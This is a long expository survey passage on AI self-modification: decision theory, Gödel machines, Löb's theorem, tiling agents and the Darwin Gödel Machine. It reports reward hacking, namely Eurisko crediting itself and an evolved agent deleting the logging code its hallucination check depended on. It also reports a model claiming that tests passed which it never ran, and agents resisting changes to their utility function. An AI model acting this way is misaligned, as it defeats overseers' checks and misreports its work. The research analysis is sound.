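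Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a flaw. Many hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational, because defecting gives a better outcome whatever the copy does. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) counters that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and Demski's *Understanding Trust* treats this as a strict condition of rationality, which CDT fails in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would see no flaw in its own reasoning. It can predict correctly that it will find the closed box empty, and it can see that agents who take one box end up richer. But it attributes their wealth to what the predictor did earlier, and nothing it observes contradicts that explanation.

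New factual beliefs can still change a CDT agent's verdict on its own theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that comparisons between decision theories depend on whether an agent's theory has a causal effect on the prediction. For example, a predictor might watch eye movements or neural activity that the theory influences. Switching theories could then change the prediction, which would give a CDT agent a reason to switch.

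The agent might also suspect that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. In that case, its choice would decide whether the predictor fills the real box. If the agent cares about the real agent's winnings, a probability of about one in a thousand that it is a simulation is enough to make taking one box the better choice, even under CDT.

### Three ways to value a changed self

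An agent that considers rewriting itself also has to decide how to value a future in which it will be different. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this with a model in which every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

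- A **hedonistic** agent judges future events by the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent judges them by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent currently earns 0.6 per step by playing well and would earn 0.1 per step once it stopped caring about chess. Each future step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

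| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves itself alone |

The hedonistic agent counts a full point for every future step, because its later self will be satisfied with anything. At worst, it becomes a "survival agent" that cares only about preserving this state. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualistic worldview are typically ignorant in this sense. This supports Bensinger's complaint that AIXI can't foresee how an upgrade or an injury would change its choices.

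For realistic agents, a theorem shows that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The designer therefore doesn't have to punish self-modification, and the agent remains free to make harmless changes, such as ones that speed up its computations. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows which actions would modify it and how, but a real machine would have to learn this.

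However, "just as good" means good according to the utility function and beliefs the agent began with. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to change that function. If it was supposed to revise its values as it learned more, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Everitt and colleagues also warn that it may remove any exploration its designers added, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. A realistic agent with a dogmatic prior could therefore remove the exploration that was meant to correct that prior.

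### Small errors in choosing a successor

The theorem also requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model for agents with one of four imperfections: slightly suboptimal choices, a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too much impatience. For an agent that has one of the last three but otherwise optimises perfectly, the ability to modify itself doesn't make worst-case performance any worse. The agent won't correct its error, but it also won't choose a successor that looks worse by its nearly correct standards.

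Suboptimal choices are more dangerous. Let ε now be the most value that the agent's choices can lose, as measured at the start, and let γ be the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the chess example. A loss of δ that begins at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1)·δ at the start. The agent may therefore accept a successor that will later lose a great deal, because the discounted loss stays within ε. The largest possible loss at step *t* is

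$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and 10 at step 67. No agent can have a value above 10, so nothing is guaranteed after that. By contrast, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can reduce the agent's value by at most 0.2 at any step, and the same error in its beliefs can reduce it by about 1.65.

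These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. But the agent itself may have little reason to object to the decline, because it has lost almost nothing by its own discounted standard. Knowing that it makes mistakes might not help either, since its reasoning about them would be subject to the same error.

### Which flaws show up as failed predictions

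A failed prediction leads an agent to correct a flaw only if another hypothesis would have predicted better and the agent's method then gives that hypothesis more weight. Many flaws never cause a failed prediction.

| Flaw | Does it lead to failed predictions? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong physical law | Yes, repeatedly | The agent replaces it |
| A reversed induction rule, also used to judge rules | Yes, but failure raises the agent's confidence | The flaw stays |
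| A dogmatic prior | No, because the agent avoids the test | The flaw stays |
| Taking both boxes after an earlier prediction | No, the agent expects the empty box | The agent repairs only future cases |
| A wrong utility function | No, because a goal predicts nothing | The agent protects it |
| Small errors in choosing successors | Perhaps, but only once the successor is in charge | The flaw may grow |

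AIXI's Cartesian boundary doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. An AIXI that recomputes its choices can learn from harmless tampering, because the tampering makes one of its predictions fail, but it can't learn from an anvil that destroys it.

AIXI's error about how its processor affects the quality of its choices is the hardest part to correct. A physical machine that assumes it will always choose the best action will often receive less reward than it expected, which is evidence of the error. But unless its designers give it hypotheses in which its own computation can go wrong, it can only attribute the shortfall to the environment, as Soares's overheating agent does.

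## Can an agent prove that its rewritten self will be sound?

An agent that only estimates how good its successors will be can drift far from its goal through small errors. A stricter agent would accept a successor only if it could prove that the change is an improvement. AIXI doesn't need such a proof, because it assumes its later choices will be perfect. A naturalised agent can't assume this. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an embedded agent's future self is part of its environment, so the agent has to work out what that self will do. Even if it knows all of its successor's code, it still has to decide whether to trust the conclusions its successor will reach.

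### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that rewrites any part of its own program as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements of formal mathematics can refer to themselves. The machine's starting program has two parts. A problem solver deals with the environment and need not be very good. Alongside it runs a proof searcher, which works as follows:

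1. It tries out many small programs that write proofs. Each has a starting probability *P*, and shorter programs have higher ones. In phase *i*, every program whose *P* is at least 2^(−*i*) gets 2^*i* × *P* steps of computing time. A program with a probability of 2^(−10) therefore gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20.
2. A proof-writing program can add a line to its proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory now contains. It can also propose a replacement for the machine's whole program.
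3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which compares switching to the replacement at a time *t*₁ with carrying on:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{carry on at } t_1)$$

4. If it is, and *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until *t*₁ and hands over control. The replacement may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

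Here *u* is the machine's utility function, typically its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. AIXItl also searches for proofs, but with a fixed routine it can never speed up. A Gödel machine can improve its own searcher, and it doesn't always need to calculate exact utilities to do so. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine will save more time than the change takes to make. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one.

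The value of carrying on with the current program includes the value of any better program that the Gödel machine's searcher might find later. Suppose that the expected reward is 600 units if the machine never changes, 650 if it makes a proposed rewrite now, and 800 if it waits for a better rewrite that the searcher would soon find. Carrying on is then worth about 800, so the machine doesn't make the first rewrite. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine does make is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The new program need not be the best possible one, because the comparison leaves out programs that the old searcher would never have found.

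The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The argument strictly needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false. A false axiom about the hardware could lead the machine to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### What the machine has to know in advance

The searcher can prove nothing about a rewrite unless its axioms already describe the machine and its surroundings. They have to cover:

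- **The hardware:** how each part of the memory changes from one cycle to the next. One axiom might state that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- **The starting program:** what the memory contains at the first step. The program can hold this description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own text.
- **The environment:** which probability distributions might be producing the inputs. Designers can allow every computable distribution or assume a completely predictable world.
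- **The goal:** what each instruction costs, which inputs count as rewards, and how these add up to utility.
- **Mathematics:** the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and so on.

This gives the machine a far more detailed description of itself than AIXI has, but the description comes from its designers. Unlike an agent with bridge hypotheses, the Gödel machine treats the relation between its program and its circuits as certain from the start. If a stray particle flips a bit in its memory, its proofs no longer describe the actual machine. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability.

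Hibbard objects that proofs can't give an agent more certainty about its environment than statistics can. Any such proof has to assume probabilities for different environments and assume that the agent's memory is reliable. He makes an exception for pure mathematics. This seems right, and it leaves a useful role for proof, because a program's source code is a mathematical object. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving machines to use it when they need very high confidence in a property of a successor's code.

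### Löb's theorem

However, there is one property of its successor's code that a proof-based agent particularly needs and can't prove. Let *T* be a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write *T* ⊢ φ when *T* proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the statement, inside *T*, that *T* proves φ. Löb's theorem is then:

$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

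If a system can prove the statement "if this system proves φ, then φ is true", it can also prove φ itself. It can therefore prove its own reliability only for statements that it already proves.

The argument assumes that *T* proves □φ → φ. It uses a self-referential sentence ψ that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ".

1. Suppose *T* proves ψ. Since checking a proof is mechanical, *T* can also prove that it proves ψ.
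2. Together, ψ and the fact that *T* proves ψ imply φ, so *T* proves φ.
3. *T* can follow steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves φ".
4. By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Putting the two together, it proves "if *T* proves ψ, then φ", which is ψ itself.
5. So *T* does prove ψ and, by step 2, φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that *T* is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

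The argument needs only a few properties of "proves", and many theories of rational belief give "believes" the same properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid this. Limiting an agent's computing power doesn't remove the problem either, since Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem in 2016 for reasoners that consider only proofs up to a certain length.

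### Two agents and a sluice gate

Suppose an agent, A, controls the sluice gate of a reservoir above a town. It opens the gate only if *T* proves that it is safe to do so. Let φ(*n*) be the statement "opening the gate by *n* centimetres will not flood the town", and suppose φ(*n*) is true for *n* up to 40. A is considering handing control of the gate to B, a much faster agent that follows the same rule.

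1. A reads B's code and proves that if B opens the gate by *n*, then *T* proves φ(*n*).
2. Before handing over, A needs to prove that if B opens the gate by *n*, then φ(*n*) is true.
3. The missing link is "if *T* proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*) is true". A needs this for every *n*, because it doesn't know which opening B will choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves the link for a given *n* only if it proves φ(*n*).

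| Opening | What *T* proves about the opening | Can A prove that B's proofs about it are reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | It is safe, by a short proof that A has found | Yes, but A already knows that this opening is safe |
| 39 cm | It is safe, by a long proof that A hasn't found | Only by doing work that would also prove the opening safe |
| 400 cm | It floods the town | No, because this would prove *T* consistent |

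In the last row, A can prove that opening the gate by four metres would flood the town, but even then it can't prove that B will never find a proof of the opposite. A could check every proof that B has time to consider, but then B's extra speed would be useless. If the designers instead build the missing link into *T* for every *n*, then by Löb's theorem *T* proves φ(400), and B may open the gate by four metres.

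The people who built A would readily approve of B because they believe that what *T* proves is true, which is also why they let A act on its proofs. Fallenstein and Soares want A to be able to justify B by the argument its designers used to justify A, but that argument cannot be made within *T*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very much like itself, as a tile repeats across a floor.

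### Does this stop a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines in two ways. First, a machine that considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same axioms is in A's position. Second, to prove that a rewrite is better, the machine has to put an upper limit on what its present program would achieve, but it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so the present program might find a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible program.

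Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but this doesn't trouble him because if there is no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". The sluice gate example counts against this reply, since people do approve successors like B by trusting mathematics that can't prove its own soundness.

Some rewrites seem to escape the obstacle. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. AIXItl would earn nothing during its very long set-up phase. A program that starts pressing at once is plainly better, whatever the old program might go on to prove, and it uses no proofs that the machine would have to trust. The obstacle matters most when the successor will go on reasoning and making its own choices, which is the case that interests designers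 of self-improving machines.

### Trust without prediction

An agent can't predict and check each choice a smarter successor will make, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. So it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study in which Fallenstein and Soares call this "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The reference entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, and this justified their belief that it was trying to win.

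Fallenstein and Soares point out that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not allow for this kind of reasoning. They doubt that real agents will ever base all their behaviour on proofs, but they study proof-based agents because a proof about every action a successor might take is their best formal model of trusting it without knowing what it will do.

### Too much trust

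Simply letting an agent trust itself removes the obstacle but leads to another failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

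An agent that uses ordinary mathematics can't trust its next self in this way, so it presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see a benefit in the obstacle, and they require that any solution to it also avoid the paradox.

### Systems that trust other systems

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let *T*₀ be standard mathematics, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. If A uses *T*₁ and B uses *T*₀, A can prove that whatever B proves is true, and so can hand over the gate to B.

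The drawback is that every successor has to use a weaker system. An agent that starts with *T*₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches *T*₀ and can no longer do so. Starting higher only delays this. An agent that started with *T*₁₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a day would reach *T*₀ in less than three years.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to continue the pattern. One, which they credit to Fallenstein, replaces the fixed number with a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. An agent can trust its successor's conclusions with κ lowered by one. Because the agent never relies on a particular value of κ, parent and successor can use the same system. But the guarantee covers only κ steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded their methods as a partial answer and left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it has to reason with probabilities.

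A different construction by Fallenstein goes further, using an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each system can trust the next one, so an agent never runs out of successors. This trust covers only statements of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a calculation can check each time separately. "At no time does the gate flood the town" qualifies if the environment is computable, but "at some time, someone presses the button" doesn't, so this kind of trust doesn't let the agent put off pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, but they still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. Their results are about what can be proved given unlimited time to find the proofs.

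A designer could also restrict what the successor does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that may think but not act. It hands its proofs to the first agent, which then has to approve only one particular action at a time. For a machine that edits its own code, this could mean limiting which parts it may rewrite, so that the rewritten code can do calculations for the first agent but never control the part that approves actions.

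More recently, James Payor has described a small tiling result in which a proof-based agent trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. This is a first step, but a self-improving agent also has to trust successors that differ from it.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

The researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, a result about proof, doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99% sure of its own reliability may therefore avoid the obstacle, but it may still be subject to the paradox. Fallenstein found that a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based agents.

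The best-developed probabilistic account of self-trust comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each "day" as it does more computing. Its defining property is that no efficient betting strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits by betting against its probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly,

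$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

where ℙₙ is its probability on day *n*, *f*(*n*) is a later day, and the wavy sign allows for an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Suppose φ is the statement that a certain distant digit of π is a 7, which the inductor now thinks has a probability of 0.1. On the supposition that its later self will give φ more than 0.9, it now gives φ at least about 0.9. It doesn't need to know what calculation will change its mind, so this trust fits the idea of Vingean reflection.

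This is weaker than A's requirement. The error shrinks in the long run, but the theorem sets no limit on it for any particular day. The inductor is computable but needs an impractical amount of computing time. It also trusts only a later stage of the same algorithm, and only about which statements are true, whereas A wants to know whether a different agent will act well. *Seeking Collaborators*, which sets out Demski's research on tiling, reports only a limited tiling result for agents that make decisions by logical induction.

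### Agents that have no wish to change

In *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport approach tiling from the opposite direction, asking when an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. They study updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A UDT agent pays because that policy is worth $45 on average, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself beforehand to ensure that it pays.

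One version of UDT chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if the environment rewards only the agent's outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because a single decision settles everything, so no version of the agent has to trust another.

An earlier version of UDT chooses each response separately, which is more realistic, but the agent can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose twice between a green and a red button, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its other choice is red, it chooses red, although always choosing green would be better. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite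 itself. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that these coordination problems don't arise and that several other conditions hold. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies the agent.

Their proof requires the agent to know that it will follow the UDT rule later, but not which action it will take. The agent must still estimate that action's value as highly as if it knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also allows each modification to change only one response.

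The theorem applies to an unbounded reasoner, which calculates every expected value exactly. A faster processor wouldn't help such an agent, so the theorem can't show whether a limited agent would be right to install one. It does show that an agent can reason about its own decision rule and find no reason to replace it, which is relevant to whether safety properties would last.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax the strongest assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice can fall short by up to ε, and the other conditions hold, its preference for a self-modification is at most ε. In a version that learns, the average size of this preference goes to zero over time. Without further conditions, such as independence between the agent's responses in different situations, the argument requires the agent to explore. A long-run average also gives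 little protection against a single fatal rewrite.

### Proofs that a machine can check today

Narrower guarantees are already possible. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies proof to programming languages that let a running program change the rules by which the computer interprets it. In Amin's design, anyone, including a language model, can propose a change, but the proposal must come with a proof. Lean, a computer program, checks every step of the proof, then accepts or rejects it.

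Her policy is that a change may add new behaviour but must leave existing behaviour intact. One proposal allows a number to be used as an operation, so that (2 3 4) produces 24 by multiplication. The system accepts it because (+ 1 2) still produces 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. No proof can show that this preserves existing behaviour, so the system refuses it. A program can change the policy itself, but only if a checkpoint one level up approves.

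This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the proofs are about how the language behaves, and the small program that checks them never has to prove its own soundness. If an agent wanted to replace that checker with another that used an equally strong system, it would face A's problem again. Amin's guarantee is also much narrower than the one A needs, since a change can preserve everything a program did before and still be a bad idea. Language models can now help find proofs, but designers first have to state formally what counts as an improvement. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, avoid this requirement by testing each new version instead.

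## Self-modification checked by testing instead of proof

A machine that can't prove a change is an improvement can still make the change, measure the result and keep the versions that do well. Lenat's Eurisko worked roughly like this around 1980. Each of its rules of thumb had a numerical worth, and some rules could write or alter others. With Lenat's guidance, Eurisko designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running. It also produced a rule that raised its own worth almost to the maximum by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

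Yudkowsky's worry about Eurisko applies to any system that relies on testing alone. A good score shows how one version did on certain tasks, but it gives no reason to expect the next version to keep a property that nobody tests for.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with the program that gives it instructions and tools for writing software. They argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to such an agent will help, because the effect depends on the model's training and on the task. For example, a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

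### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) can rewrite the Python code around its language model, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. It can't change the model itself, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the self-modifications. It also can't change the outer program that stores the agents, chooses which to modify and tests the results.

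The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each of 80 rounds then went as follows:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance, and having many working children lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
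3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the strongest agents attempt up to 200.
5. The outer program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. It discards the rest.

The archive keeps weaker agents because one of them may contain an idea that becomes useful several generations later. The archive also limits the damage from a bad choice of successor. Tětek and colleagues showed that a line of successors can drift a long way through small errors, but in the DGM a bad change harms only one branch, and the outer program can return to any earlier agent.

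The archive also provides a simple answer to the anvil problem. An agent that deletes its own editing tool has done the equivalent of dropping an anvil on its head. The agent's parent is still in the archive, so the search can recover even though the agent never foresaw the danger. This works only while the damage stays inside the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the agents run. The archive does not help if a mistake harms the outside world or the computer that holds the archive.

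### Did the agents really improve?

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with a different language model or on a benchmark not used in the agents' development.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
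| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is good evidence that the search found some improvements that don't depend on one model's quirks. The changes were mostly practical ones that a human programmer might make. In one especially useful change, the agent stopped overwriting whole files and instead used a command that replaces one exact piece of text with another. The command fails if the text is missing or appears more than once. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

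Some of the measured improvement was probably luck. The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Scores on small tests vary by chance, so an agent that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run will score below 39% or above 51% on 60 of them about a third of the time. Picking the best of many agents therefore favours those that happened to do unusually well on the chosen tasks.

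Two comparison runs help separate the effects of self-modification and the archive. In one, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made every modification. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that as the DGM's agents got better at coding, they also got better at improving agents. The other run had no archive and always modified the latest working version. It made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad change made the next improvement harder. But in the full DGM, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents.

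A single run on SWE-bench was expensive and took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

### A perfect score for a failed repair

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the DGM to repair a specific fault. After a very long series of inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

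To measure this, the experimenters had the agent's code print markers whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent that avoided this scored 1 point and could earn up to 1 more, with the full point for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

After 150 rounds, the second-best agent scored 1.67 and had partly solved the problem. The top-scoring agent got a perfect 2.0 without solving it, by removing the code that logged the markers so that the check had nothing to detect. The experimenters had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't hide it.

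Like Eurisko's self-crediting rule, this agent had raised its score without doing what its designers meant the score to measure. The designers couldn't detect this from the score alone, so they needed another check, such as reading the agent's code.

### Letting the system change more

Several later systems still modify the agent's code but improve the search for modifications. The DGM assumes that an agent that does well on coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) relies less on this assumption because it judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has tested so far.

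Other systems change the evidence an agent studies before editing itself. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) pools the code changes and test logs of two parent agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find out which behaviours help, since a single agent's log may contain little information about why it failed.

A third approach lets the system change more of itself, or change itself at other times. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) edits its entire codebase, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that its score on a random subset of SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that in Hyperagents (2026), the system can also modify the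 procedure that produces its modifications. Gödel Agent, which predates the DGM, could already do this by patching its own program as it ran.

It is hard to tell which of these methods works best. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3% for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues, but the systems used different language models, which could account for much of the gap.

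The more of itself a system can edit, the more important it is to keep the test out of its reach. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise its score would be to change the test. AIDE² (2026) keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation is a sensible precaution, but the DGM's agent defeated a check it couldn't see.

### Which flaws can a test repair?

Outside testing can correct flaws that an agent would never notice in itself. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior stays still because it expects disaster if it moves, but a tester can run a variant that moves and record its higher reward. Similarly, a tester who ranks agents by their winnings in Newcomb's problem will select those that take one box, even though causal decision theory recommends taking both.

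Testing also avoids part of the Cartesian agent's difficulty with upgrades. The agent may have no hypothesis in which a faster processor improves its choices, but someone else can install the processor and measure whether the agent's choices improve. However, Rob's objection to rewarding upgrades still applies, because the agent's own intelligence would be of little use in finding the next upgrade.

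Rare failures are harder to catch. Suppose that B, the faster agent that might take over the sluice gate, would flood the town once in 10,000 openings. B would have a 98% chance of getting through 200 trials without a flood. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flood, A would need about 30,000 trials in a simulation accurate enough to include whatever causes the flood. A proof, where one exists, covers every opening, although it also depends on an accurate description of the gate and the river.

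Testing doesn't protect against choosing the wrong thing to measure. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents worse in that respect with each generation. They suggest giving the system a part it can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it, though someone would still have to decide what that part should look for.

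In 2026, AI systems were much better at raising a score than at judging which research was worth doing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten. According to Anthropic, the best methods also worked on benchmarks that the experimenters had withheld and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes it less likely that the agents had only gamed the original tests. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. AI systems also do well in other fields where experiments return a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments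 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

A research proposal has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most models' results were hard to distinguish from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, and the researchers' preferences could also be wrong. More importantly, none of these systems was repairing its own reasoning. The agents that reduced deception were training other models, and the models in *TASTE* were judging research proposals, so neither result settles whether an agent could choose a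 good test for its own successor.

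## Designs that place the agent inside the world it models

An outer program stored, ran and scored every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so none of them needed a theory of the computer it ran on. A naturalised agent needs such a theory, and Bensinger's bridge hypotheses were only an informal sketch of one. Other researchers have tried to state the theory in full. They have made substantial progress in defining such an agent and its beliefs, but much less in showing that it would learn.

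### An agent that its environment computes

The earliest of these attempts moved the agent into its environment one part at a time. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring let the environment read and rewrite the agent's source code. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), they let the environment alter the agent's memory but not its code.

AIXI keeps a perfect record of everything it has done and seen. Orseau and Ring show that if something can tamper with this record, then in some environments only an agent that acts partly at random can be optimal. Suppose a door opens when a robot presses the left button and then the right one, but the environment wipes the robot's memory after every press. A robot that always does the same thing in the same state will press one button forever and never open the door. A robot that chooses each button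 by tossing a coin has a one-in-four chance of opening it with any two consecutive presses.

They also find that trustworthy memories are hard to guarantee, even with infinite computing power. This affects Wyeth's repair of AIXI, which recomputes past actions from stored percepts and so depends on nobody having altered those percepts.

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), go further and put the whole agent in the environment's hands. Each step of their first model works as follows:

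1. The agent's current program outputs an action and a draft of the program it would like to run next.
2. The environment receives both.
3. The environment returns an observation, together with the program that the agent will in fact run next.

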